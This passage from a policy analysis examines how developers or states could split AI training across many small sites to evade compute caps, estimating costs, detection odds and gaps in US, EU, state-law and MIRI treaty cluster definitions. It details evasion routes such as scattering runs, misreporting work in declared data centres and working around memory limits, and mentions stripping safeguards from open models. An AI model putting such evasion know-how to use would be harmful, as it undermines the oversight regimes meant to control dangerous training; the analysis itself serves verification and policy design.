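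Distribution losses can't explain that jump, because η is about 0.4 in the largest case, slightly better than with 34 sites. The chips probably spend most of their time waiting for data. At 40% of their rated speed for two years, the 75,300 H100s in the largest case would perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 15 times what the run needs even before the losses. A model large enough to make good use of 10²⁶ operations doesn't fit in one small site, so several sites would have to share each copy and send intermediate results over 100-megabit lines. If this explanation is right, the developer of the largest run is buying the chips mainly for their memory and leaving most of their speed unused.

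Those 75,300 chips are also a lot to hide. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put Europe's entire operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, though their count seems to include far fewer chips than Epoch AI's worldwide count.

Rahman's totals leave out facilities and staff. At the electricity price used earlier, two years of electricity, excluding cooling, would cost about $1.2 million for 34 sites and $166 million for 4,706, which is small compared with the cost of the hardware. Repairs matter more for secrecy than for the budget. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 34-site run would have a fault every four days and the 4,706-site run would have about 36 a day.

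The speed of the internet connection makes a large difference, but mainly at the low end. These are the cheapest ways Rahman found to reach 10²⁵ operations after distribution losses:

| Connection at each site | Sites | Hardware | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 megabits a second | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 megabits a second | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
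| 300 megabits a second | 23 | $19 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 | $13 million | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

The two fastest connections save money partly because the cheapest option at those speeds is a smaller model, which is worth less. Signal delay makes little difference at any speed, because each exchange takes far longer than the signal takes to travel. With gigabit business lines, a developer could use 16 sites for this run and spend less than half as much, so a verifier shouldn't treat 34 sites as the minimum.

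### Estimates far beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. His larger cases involve at least ten times as many parameters and up to 250 times as many copies.

The published scaling laws for DiLoCo have a similar gap. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the researchers checked their predictions by training models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The predictions held, and DiLoCo did better than conventional data-parallel training while communicating over 100 times less. But they only simulated training for models the size of Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Google did train a 12-billion-parameter model, and Douillard reports that the run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. However, it used only four regions, connected by links 20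 to 50 times as fast as those Rahman assumes.

Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, is the largest real run he cites. He says it confirms the simulator's predictions at 72 billion parameters, because the model matched Llama 2 70B after training on far fewer tokens. The match is weaker support than it seems, because almost three years of improvements in training data and methods separate the two models, and those improvements could make up for a considerable loss from splitting the run across sites. The run also had so few contributors that it provides almost no evidence about training across hundreds of sites.

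Epoch AI's analysis of training over the internet provides a rough check on Rahman's figures. If losses grow at the rate it uses, splitting a run is like dividing the compute by about 2 at 34 sites and about 5 at 4,706. Rahman's penalty is larger for the smaller network, at 2.7, and much smaller for the larger one, at 2.5. Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes. Sites that synchronise more often drift apart less but wait longer, and η doesn't count the waiting. There are no measurements from thousands of sites to show which estimate is closer.

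Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough hardware for it this decade. This shortage offers little reassurance about a large company hiding a training run, because the company could use its own chips instead of recruiting contributors.

The Chinchilla formula comes from models of up to 280 billion parameters and about 6 × 10²³ operations, so Rahman's χ could also be too high or too low for bigger runs. Runs in which sites share a copy of the model are especially hard to predict. If Rahman uses a cautious estimate of compression losses instead of his best guess, a run of 2,000 sites, with eight sharing each copy, loses 49% of its quality-adjusted compute.

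He also lists three assumptions that favour the evader. The first is that all sites finish each round together, which matters little now that methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can cope with late or missing sites. The second is that the developer is willing to train for years. The third, and perhaps the most doubtful, is that good training text is unlimited. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has yet collected from the open web. Even the 34-site run needs 29 trillion, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 used. A developer who had to repeat text would get a worse model for the same money.

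Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the simulator. In related work from MIRI, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a treaty would need further monitoring or restrictions if distributed methods advanced far enough to train catastrophically dangerous models across permitted clusters. Ansari is unsure whether low-communication training can keep up with the frontier, but thinks continued progress could make frontier runs harder to detect within a decade.

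The uncertainties matter least for the small runs. If η were half what Rahman estimates, the 10²⁵ run would need around 70 sites and perhaps $60 million, which many companies could still afford. Rahman sees substantial uncertainty at 10²⁶, so the $3.8 billion figure indicates little more than the order of magnitude.

### A comparison with today's largest models

Rahman claims that such runs could produce models "as capable as current frontier models", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers also calls them frontier-level. His results don't support that claim, which goes further than saying the runs could exceed every legal threshold.

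His largest case is worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations after both adjustments. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI, the largest published estimate for a real model was about 5 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 24 times as much. χ may be too harsh, and nobody has applied the same adjustment to Grok 4, but the Grok 4 estimate is still five times the 10²⁶ operations that remain after distribution losses alone.

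The gap has probably grown since then. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) informally estimates that the largest runs of 2026 use around 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, 13 to 62 times as many as Rahman's largest case, depending on the adjustment. The figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is closer to the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, for which Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a low-precision estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵.

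Small sites are also short of memory, which measures of raw compute don't capture. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so developers can add parameters without a matching increase in operations. Nesov estimates that using an eighth of the parameters at a time is worth about as much as tripling the compute, and that the largest models of 2026 have around 10 trillion parameters. At 14 bytes of memory per parameter, training one copy of such a model would take about 140 terabytes, the combined memory of about 110 sites with 16 H100s each. Those sites would have to exchange intermediate results constantly over slow connections.

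But a model doesn't have to match the frontier to be dangerous. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations with methods from the second half of 2026 would be equivalent to more than 3 × 10²⁶ with those of early 2024. A developer with current methods could therefore train a model much better than Claude 3 Opus, but would still be well behind companies with the same methods and far more chips.

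A limit on site size that makes a dangerous model unaffordable today may not do so for long, because hardware costs fall steeply as better methods reduce the computation needed. If software efficiency improved by 50% a year, the rate Rahman expects under a treaty restricting AI research, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁵ two years later. According to his table, the hardware cost for small sites would fall from $3.8 billion to not much more than $441 million. If efficiency tripled each year instead, the cost would fall to about $35 million over the same period.

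### More sites, more chances of exposure

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), in which Rahman summarises his findings, argues that secrecy would fail because technicians must visit every site and any of them might report it. How strong this argument is depends on the number of sites. If each site has the same independent chance, p, of being reported during the run, then with n sites

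chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

There is no evidence from which to estimate p. Taking 0.1% purely as an illustration, with ten times less and ten times more for comparison, gives:

| Sites | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 34 | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |
| 625 | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 4,706 | 38% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Rahman's post refers to tens of thousands of sites, although the largest case in his paper has 4,706. For a network of thousands, his conclusion holds unless the risk at each site is tiny. It is much less convincing for the 34 sites that could exceed the EU's threshold without notifying anyone, and hardly convincing at all for the two that could exceed the treaty's cap.

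However, the sites' chances of being reported are unlikely to be independent. If 25 maintenance teams each looked after 25 sites, and each team reported either all its sites or none, there would be only 25 separate chances of a report. At 0.1% each, the total risk would be 2.5% instead of 46%. But a technician who services 25 identical server rooms under 25 company names has much more reason to be suspicious than one who sees a single room, so the risk per team would probably be well above 0.1%. A first report could also raise the risk at the other sites, because investigators would learn what the sites look like and who supplies them.

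The formula also leaves out the people who work on the whole run, such as the engineers who manage the training and the staff who pay for the chips. If there were a 5% chance that one of them reported it, the total would rise from 3% to 8% for 34 sites, but only from 46% to 49% for 625 sites. In a small network, the central team would therefore be a bigger risk to the developer than the sites.

One report can end the run only if the regulator takes it seriously and inspects the site, and the evidence there leads to other sites. Because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training after losing sites, Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites in a coordinated way instead of one by one.

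### A short run or a long one

Ordinarily, competition limits how far a developer can stretch out a run to save on sites, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money can overtake it. Rahman uses a published formula for the longest worthwhile run:

longest run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

The rates, expressed as natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, currently add up to about 2.67 a year, which limits a run to about four and a half months. Rahman expects that a treaty restricting chips and research would lower the total to about 0.49, which would raise the limit to 740 days.

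The two-year limit therefore applies where a strict treaty has already slowed everyone down. Rahman nevertheless uses it to estimate the cost of violating the EU's AI Act, which is in force without such a treaty. A developer who had to finish in four and a half months would need at least 5.4 times as much hardware, or more than 180 sites costing about $165 million. The true figures would be higher, since adding sites increases the losses. Rahman says that his cases would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months. In that time, the 34 sites would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well above the treaty's cap but below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

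The effect of run length on secrecy depends on when people are most likely to notice something. To finish the 10²⁵ run in six months, the developer would need 136 sites if efficiency stayed the same, or about 190 if losses grew at the rate Epoch AI's figures suggest. With more illustrative percentages, the chance of at least one report would be:

| Source of the risk | Two years, 34 sites | Six months, 190 sites |
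|---|---|---|
| Setting up a site: 0.1% each | 3% | 17% |
| Operating a site: 0.05% a year each | 3% | 5% |
| Setting up sites, plus 5% a year from the central team | 13% | 19% |
| Operating sites, plus 5% a year from the central team | 13% | 7% |

Each site requires its own purchases, leases and installation, any of which could be detected, so these steps make a short run with many sites riskier. The chance that someone on the central team leaks, or that a former member defects, grows every month regardless of the number of sites. If leaks and defections are the main dangers, the developer does better to finish quickly.

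Investigators would usually prefer a longer training run, because it may take a year for a supplier's records to yield a lead or for a former employee to come forward, and they need that information before the developer has a finished model. Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted, and notes that a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on just a few. But even two years may give investigators less time than it seems. The 34-site run would pass the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations in its first four weeks, and the developer could save a usable, if weaker, copy of the model at any point after that.

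## Who could hide a run this way

To hide a split run, a developer needs a motive, a supply of chips, enough staff for all the sites, and some confidence that nobody involved will talk. Few developers have all four, and most of those few could get what they want more easily another way.

### Split runs that nobody hides

The leading AI companies already split training runs among several data centres because they can't get enough power in one place. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

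Microsoft advertises its split sites. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes two huge data centres in different states that can work on the same training job, with more to follow. The company says the sites are far apart because of where land and power are available. It has also set aside 120,000 miles of optical fibre for the network, some newly built and some bought years earlier.

Sites like these are easy to find. The 96 data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue have 15.1 GW of computing equipment in total, an average of about 157 MW each. That is roughly 16 times the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

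It is harder to tell what a known site is doing. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company can use its network to move different kinds of AI work among its sites as needed. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Companies also openly split training runs across sites, which makes concealment slightly easier because heavy traffic between distant AI sites is no longer unusual.

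### A leading AI company under domestic rules

Current laws give a leading company little reason to hide a run, because they mostly require information and safety tests and don't forbid the training. California's law applies above 10²⁶ operations and has a maximum penalty of $1 million. Rahman estimates that a run of that size would take $3.8 billion of hardware at small sites, so a company that only wanted to avoid the paperwork would spend far less by breaking the law openly and paying the fine. A compute cap that prevented it from training its next model would give it a much stronger motive to hide a run.

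The company would have no trouble finding chips or technicians. Its main weakness would be that the engineers running the training might report it, since they could probably find work at a competitor if they lost their jobs.

But a company with a million H100-equivalents could cheat more cheaply by training the model in its own known data centres and reporting the work as something else, since it would need no new leases, purchases or sites. At 30% of rated speed, about 1% of its chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. To catch this, a regulator would have to audit what the company does with its declared chips rather than search for hidden buildings.

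By using small sites, the company would also lose its main advantage. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead even if decentralised training improves, since they can adopt any useful method. Small sites are most short of memory, and the largest companies can better afford fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

### A smaller company just above a threshold

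A smaller company planning a run slightly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to spend about $20 million more on hardware to hide it across small sites, which triple the cost by Rahman's estimate. Hiding the run would make financial sense only if complying with the EU's duties, which include safety evaluations and adversarial testing, cost more than that or delayed a valuable product.

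The company could instead train on 10% less text and stay below the threshold legally, with very little loss of quality, so scattering the run is a poor choice for almost any company near the threshold. A company that needed several times the threshold would have a better reason to hide, but it would also need more sites.

Even if the authorities missed a small company's purchase of $31 million of hardware, the company would struggle to hide the purchase from its investors, accountants and staff. Customers and regulators could also test the finished model, and an unexpectedly good one would raise questions about how the company trained it.

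Moving the chips abroad wouldn't avoid the EU's rules, which cover models offered in the EU wherever the developer trains them. It might not put the chips beyond the home government's reach either. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that a local data centre doesn't guarantee a country digital sovereignty if a foreign organisation runs it. An American company that rents from an American-run data centre in Asia may therefore still have a supplier that answers to US authorities.

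### A state that has signed a compute cap

A government that has signed a compute cap has the strongest motive to hide a run, because breaking the cap could give it a lead while its rivals hold back. It can also order companies to hand over chips, use soldiers or intelligence officers as technicians, and imprison people who talk. A whistleblower would have nobody in the country to report to, so the main threats to secrecy would be foreign intelligence services, defectors and treaty inspectors.

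A government that wanted to hide chips would do best to set them aside before the agreement starts. In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing chips come under monitoring when governments declare them at the outset. If tracking of new chips also works, a government can't add to its hidden stock later. An incomplete first declaration would therefore do more damage than later smuggling.

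But a state with enough hidden chips would usually do better to keep them together. At 30% of rated speed, 10,000 H100s in one building could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 13 months. At Rahman's prices, that cluster would cost about $500 million. His version of the same run, spread across small sites, takes more than seven times as many chips and lasts two years.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of that size. A government that controls the land, the power supply and the airspace has advantages in hiding one that no company has, although Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres in general as "costly to conceal".

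Scattering does help a state in one way, since inspectors who find one site haven't found the whole run. This might matter if the cap were low. A run of 10²⁴ operations fits in two small rooms, so the state would lose almost nothing by putting them in different places. At higher caps, one hidden site is likely to be cheaper unless foreign intelligence is very good at finding large sites.

### A state outside the cap, or a company under export controls

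A state that never signed the cap has no legal limit to evade and can train openly, though it might still fear sanctions or an attack. Brookings reports a claim by Iranian state media that Iran's Revolutionary Guards targeted a data centre in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence work. Damage to transformers or cooling equipment can shut down a large cluster, so a government expecting an attack might spread out its chips. It would probably choose a handful of medium-sized sites, since it needs to survive the attack but doesn't need complete secrecy.

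For a company under export controls, the problem is getting chips. The smuggling cases suggest that thousands of chips can cross borders illegally, and low-communication training would let the company use chips from several small shipments together, even if they arrived in different cities. But once the chips are in a country whose government doesn't object to them, the company can put them in one data centre. Suppliers, shipping agents and customs officers are more likely to expose the purchase than anyone at the site is to expose the training.

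Copying an existing model can be cheaper than buying so much hardware. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. Three US security agencies later made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies say distillation substantially shortens development and reduces its cost. Both accusers have an interest,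 Anthropic as a competitor and the agencies as part of a government that restricts chip sales to China.

Distillation is a kind of structuring, since the copying company spreads its requests over many accounts and providers so that no single one handles all of them. The agencies list use that continues day and night, without the pauses of a human customer, as one warning sign, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

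A company that copies another model's answers still needs a capable model of its own to train on them, and it has to pay for the answers. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million partly because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Distillation does reduce the number of chips a company needs, which makes any remaining training easier to hide.

### A criminal or extremist group

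A criminal or extremist group that wanted a model for fraud, hacking or weapons would have little reason to build one from scratch. It could download an open model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, which takes far less compute than the original training. Kryś and colleagues also consider this later stage of training, called post-training, especially well suited to scattered computers.

Some criminal organisations could afford the $1.6 million of hardware for a run of 10²⁴ operations. Engineers who can train a large model would be harder to get than the hardware, and any recruit might be an informant. With only two sites, a few trusted members could do the physical work. There appears to be no documented case of such a group training a large language model from scratch, though that may only be because using someone else's model is easier.

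### An open volunteer community

Open training projects are meant to give people an alternative to models controlled by a few large companies, and they have attracted investors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in decentralised AI had raised about $145 million. This is nearly five times the hardware cost of Rahman's run of 10²⁵ operations, but the money is divided among six companies that also have to pay salaries.

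Training across many sites is the cheapest option for these projects because the contributors already own or rent the computers and maintain them. It does not hide the run. An open project that crossed a legal threshold without permission would be breaking the rule openly, perhaps hoping that no government could stop all its contributors.

### Which countermeasures would work against whom

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them, and by the burden on everyone else:

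| Countermeasure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | medium | medium | low |
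| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

He recommends the last four. The ratings are one author's judgements, supported by arguments but not by any test or survey of experts.

His two categories are also very broad. "Non-state" covers both a large AI company and an extremist group, but a reward is more likely to tempt a company's engineer than a committed extremist. Similarly, challenge inspections might work moderately well against a state that has agreed to admit inspectors, but a state outside the treaty can refuse them.

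### Whether the reassuring view of 2025 still holds

In 2025 Transformer argued that split training was not yet a policy emergency, because few companies had enough chips and each site in a frontier run would be too big to hide. Even if a developer could make the sites small enough, it would need to connect them with large amounts of new fibre, and governments would notice the construction.

Later evidence has weakened the argument about fibre the most. The four-region run that Douillard describes and Covenant-72B have shown that distributed training can work over existing kinds of connection. Rahman's simulation also undermines the claim about site size for runs of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, which are now well below the frontier.

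The argument still holds for the largest models. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Covenant-72B is little evidence against his claim, because it used about 1/2,700 of the compute that Nesov estimates for the largest runs of 2026. Serious training also still depends on specialised chips from a few factories, so Mueller, a much more sceptical writer whom Ansari discusses, goes too far in claiming that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure.

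Split training is still not an emergency, mainly because no compute cap is in force and existing rules are easy to obey. A strict cap would give developers a reason to hide runs this way, and they could already exceed a low cap using a few small sites.

In the table below, E marks answers based mainly on published evidence, including simulations and official allegations, and J marks answers based mainly on judgement.

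| Actor | Motive to hide | Can it get the chips? | Can it staff many sites? | Who could expose it? | Is scattering its cheapest option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | weak now, strong under a cap (J) | yes, it already owns them (E) | yes (J) | its engineers and auditors (J) | no, misreporting work in known data centres is cheaper (J) |
| Smaller company near a threshold | weak (J) | yes, for 10²⁵ operations (E) | with difficulty (J) | staff, investors and suppliers (J) | no, it can train slightly less (J) |
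| State that signed a cap | strong (J) | yes, if it leaves them out of its first declaration (J) | yes (J) | foreign intelligence, defectors and inspectors (J) | usually not, except under a very low cap (J) |
| State outside the cap | weak, unless it fears attack or sanctions (J) | depends on export controls (J) | yes (J) | foreign intelligence (J) | no, it can train openly (J) |
| Company under export controls | strong for purchases, weak for training (J) | some, through smuggling (E) | yes (J) | suppliers, shippers and customs officers (J) | no, distillation reduces the chips it needs (E) |
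| Criminal or extremist group | strong (J) | enough for 10²⁴ operations, if well funded (J) | only a few (J) | informants and police (J) | no, it can adapt an existing model (J) |
| Open volunteer community | weak, because it needs publicity (E) | not yet enough for 10²⁵ operations (E) | yes, contributors run their own (E) | anyone who follows the project (E) | yes, but it hides nothing (E) |

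## How reporting rules define a computing cluster

A cluster threshold can let a developer split a training run across sites without needing to keep it secret, because an owner whose sites are all below the threshold has nothing to register. A training threshold still applies to the whole run, so a developer who doesn't report it breaks the law and escapes the consequences only if nobody finds out.

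### The American definitions of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Owners had to disclose where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. In September 2024 the department proposed a regular reporting rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), with a somewhat different definition:

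| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | none |
| Links | "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" |
| Speed, for AI training | "theoretical maximum computing capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second" | more than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |

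"Transitively connected" means that two machines count as part of the same cluster even if they are linked only through other machines. The proposed rule excluded sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, because manufacturers often advertise the higher speed it allows.

An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

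or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. However, neither definition specified the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 is twice as fast, and about 50,000 would be enough.

Under the proposed rule, owners would have had to notify the department every quarter of any cluster or training run planned for the next six months, and then answer its questions within 30 days. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models.

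A cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second was far too high to catch every installation that could train a reportable model. The order also required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. At 30% of rated speed, a cluster just below the cluster threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. To make a run of that size take at least two years at any unregistered site, the threshold would have to be

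10²⁶ ÷ (63 million seconds × 0.30) ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

or about 5,300 H100-equivalents. Even then, a developer could finish sooner by using several sites.

The order's single-data-centre condition made splitting especially easy. A company with three data centres of 40,000 H100s each would have had no reportable cluster, however fast the connections between them. The 2024 proposal removed that condition, but it is unclear whether a long-distance cable between two data centres would have counted as "data center networking". The 300-gigabit limit was also higher than distributed training may need. In Google DeepMind's simulation of training across eight data centres, low-communication training needed less than one gigabit a second and conventional training needed 198.

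The cluster definition had a bigger effect on the order's planned reports about foreign cloud customers. Until the department set other criteria, these reports applied only if a model needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a co-located cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster requirement undermined the training threshold, because a customer could lawfully avoid the report by splitting the run between two data centres.

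President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the 2024 proposal had become a final rule.

### Newer definitions based on size

The US rule on remote access to chips has a much lower limit, about 750 H100-equivalents, but it is an export control and doesn't create a general register of clusters.

Some definitions of large sites serve other purposes. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, applies to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, enough for about 77,000 H100s, not counting the power used for cooling. The order aims to speed up construction, so developers have a reason to show that their projects qualify, but anyone trying to hide small sites would not apply.

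### Laws based on training compute

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws set their thresholds by training compute:

| Law | Operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | notify the European Commission; carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | publish safety practices; report serious incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
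| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | publish a safety framework; report risk assessments and serious incidents; undergo yearly audits |

None of these thresholds depends on where the chips are. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, on the Illinois General Assembly's website, defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a model above the threshold. The word "initiates" could make the organiser of an open training network responsible, even if no contributor performs more than a small share of the operations. The 2024 federal proposal addressed the same problem by defining "company" to include "any other organized group of persons".

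The state laws mostly require information about how a company manages risk, and don't provide a register of training runs. The heavier duties also apply only to large developers, which in Illinois means those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A smaller company would therefore have fewer duties, even if it could afford a run of 10²⁶ operations.

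Since the developer counts its own operations, a regulator would have to learn of an unreported run another way. An Illinois law provides several ways. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). A summary or incident report could mention a model that officials didn't know about. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

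The main thing Illinois's law adds to the California and New York requirements is independent audits. An auditor with access to a company's accounts could notice chips or rental bills that don't match its declared work. But the audits begin only in January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They also cover only companies that the state already recognises as large frontier developers. Employees are a more likely source of information about other companies.

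The European Commission can act on a developer's notification or on a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The panel might issue a warning if a released model performed much better than its declared compute would suggest. Outsiders would have no such clue about a model that the developer kept secret, and the AI Act's duties apply only to models offered in the EU.

Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would replace the state rules with a national standard whose duties depend on the developer's size. A single standard would simplify compliance but wouldn't by itself help a regulator find an unreported run.

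### Sixteen H100s under the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a cluster threshold and three training thresholds. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.

The treaty would require registration of any "covered chip cluster", which originally meant a set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s that met at least one of three conditions:

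- The chips are in the same place. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building are an example.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- The chips are "networked to perform workloads together", at any speed.

The treaty multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't change the size of a cluster.

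MIRI set its treaty's threshold at 25 gigabits a second because almost no home or office has a connection that fast. That protects ordinary internet users but doesn't prevent distributed training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making large training runs prohibitively slow by limiting connections between groups of chips to about one megabit a second, 1/25,000 of the treaty's threshold. If a treaty used one megabit a second to define a cluster, almost any AI chips that communicate over the internet would count as one cluster. No connection speed can separate training from ordinary business use, because training now works over ordinary business connections.

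The third condition is therefore the main legal restriction on split runs. In Rahman's run of 10²⁵ operations, 34 sites train one model together, so their 544 chips would count as a single illegal cluster under the treaty. MIRI acknowledges that the condition would be difficult to enforce, because the owner of one site could deny any connection to the others.

A developer could also commit smaller violations in a single room that falls under the size limit. Running at 30% of rated speed, 16 H100s could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about 24 days and the 10²³ limit on retraining existing models in about eight months. The developer would be breaking the treaty in both cases, but the room would not have to be registered.

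### The memory amendment

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the amount in 16 H100s. A set of chips that meets one of the three conditions now counts as a covered cluster if it exceeds either the computing limit or the memory limit.

The amendment addresses chips that have a lot of memory relative to their speed. Together, 50 A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, which lets a site train a much larger model. Rahman estimates that the amendment would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

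The main benefit of the amended rule is that more sites would violate it on their own. Each of the 34 sites has 2,304 GB of memory, from GH200s with 144 GB each. Inspectors who found one of these sites would only need to measure the hardware in the room, without linking it to the other 33.

A developer would respond by choosing different hardware. Rahman estimates that training a model of the same quality within the memory limit would take about five times as many sites, and that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50% more. In an earlier blog post, MIRI gave the same increase in sites but claimed that the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of training frontier-scale models.

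These estimates depend heavily on the hardware the developer would otherwise have used. At Rahman's prices, a site with 16 GH200s costs about $900,000, and one with 16 H100s, which has exactly the permitted memory, costs about $810,000. Replacing the GH200 sites with five times as many H100 sites would cost about four and a half times as much. The result is closer to the estimates if the developer had planned sites with 50 A100s. The memory limit allows only 16 A100s per site, so five times as many sites would need 1.6 times as many chips and cost 1.6 times as much, which is between the two published claims.

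The amendment wouldn't raise the cost in several of Rahman's cases, because his cheapest runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations already use sites of 16 H100s. The smaller run matters most, because 10²⁴ is the treaty's cap and two such sites are enough to exceed it. With 300-megabit connections, the cheapest run of 10²⁵ operations also uses only H100 sites, though it produces a weaker model. The amendment rules out some attractive hardware, especially for mid-sized runs on slow connections, but it doesn't close the loophole, as MIRI claims it does.

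### The definitions applied to three examples

The table below applies each rule to three arrangements: one data centre with 120,000 H100s; three data centres with 40,000 H100s each, linked at 400 gigabits a second; and the 34 small sites with GH200s. Each of the first two arrangements trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the third trains one with slightly more than 10²⁵.

| Rule | One large data centre | Three linked data centres | 34 small sites |
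|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order's cluster definition (revoked) | covered | not covered | not covered |
| 2024 proposal's cluster definition (never in force) | covered | covered if the links count as data-centre networking | not covered |
| US remote access rule, for restricted foreign users | covered | covered | not covered, because 544 chips are below the limit |
| EU AI Act, if the model is offered in the EU | covered | covered | covered |
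| California, New York and Illinois laws | covered | covered | not covered, because the run is too small |
| Draft treaty, original | covered | covered | covered only as a group |
| Draft treaty, amended | covered | covered | covered, each site separately |

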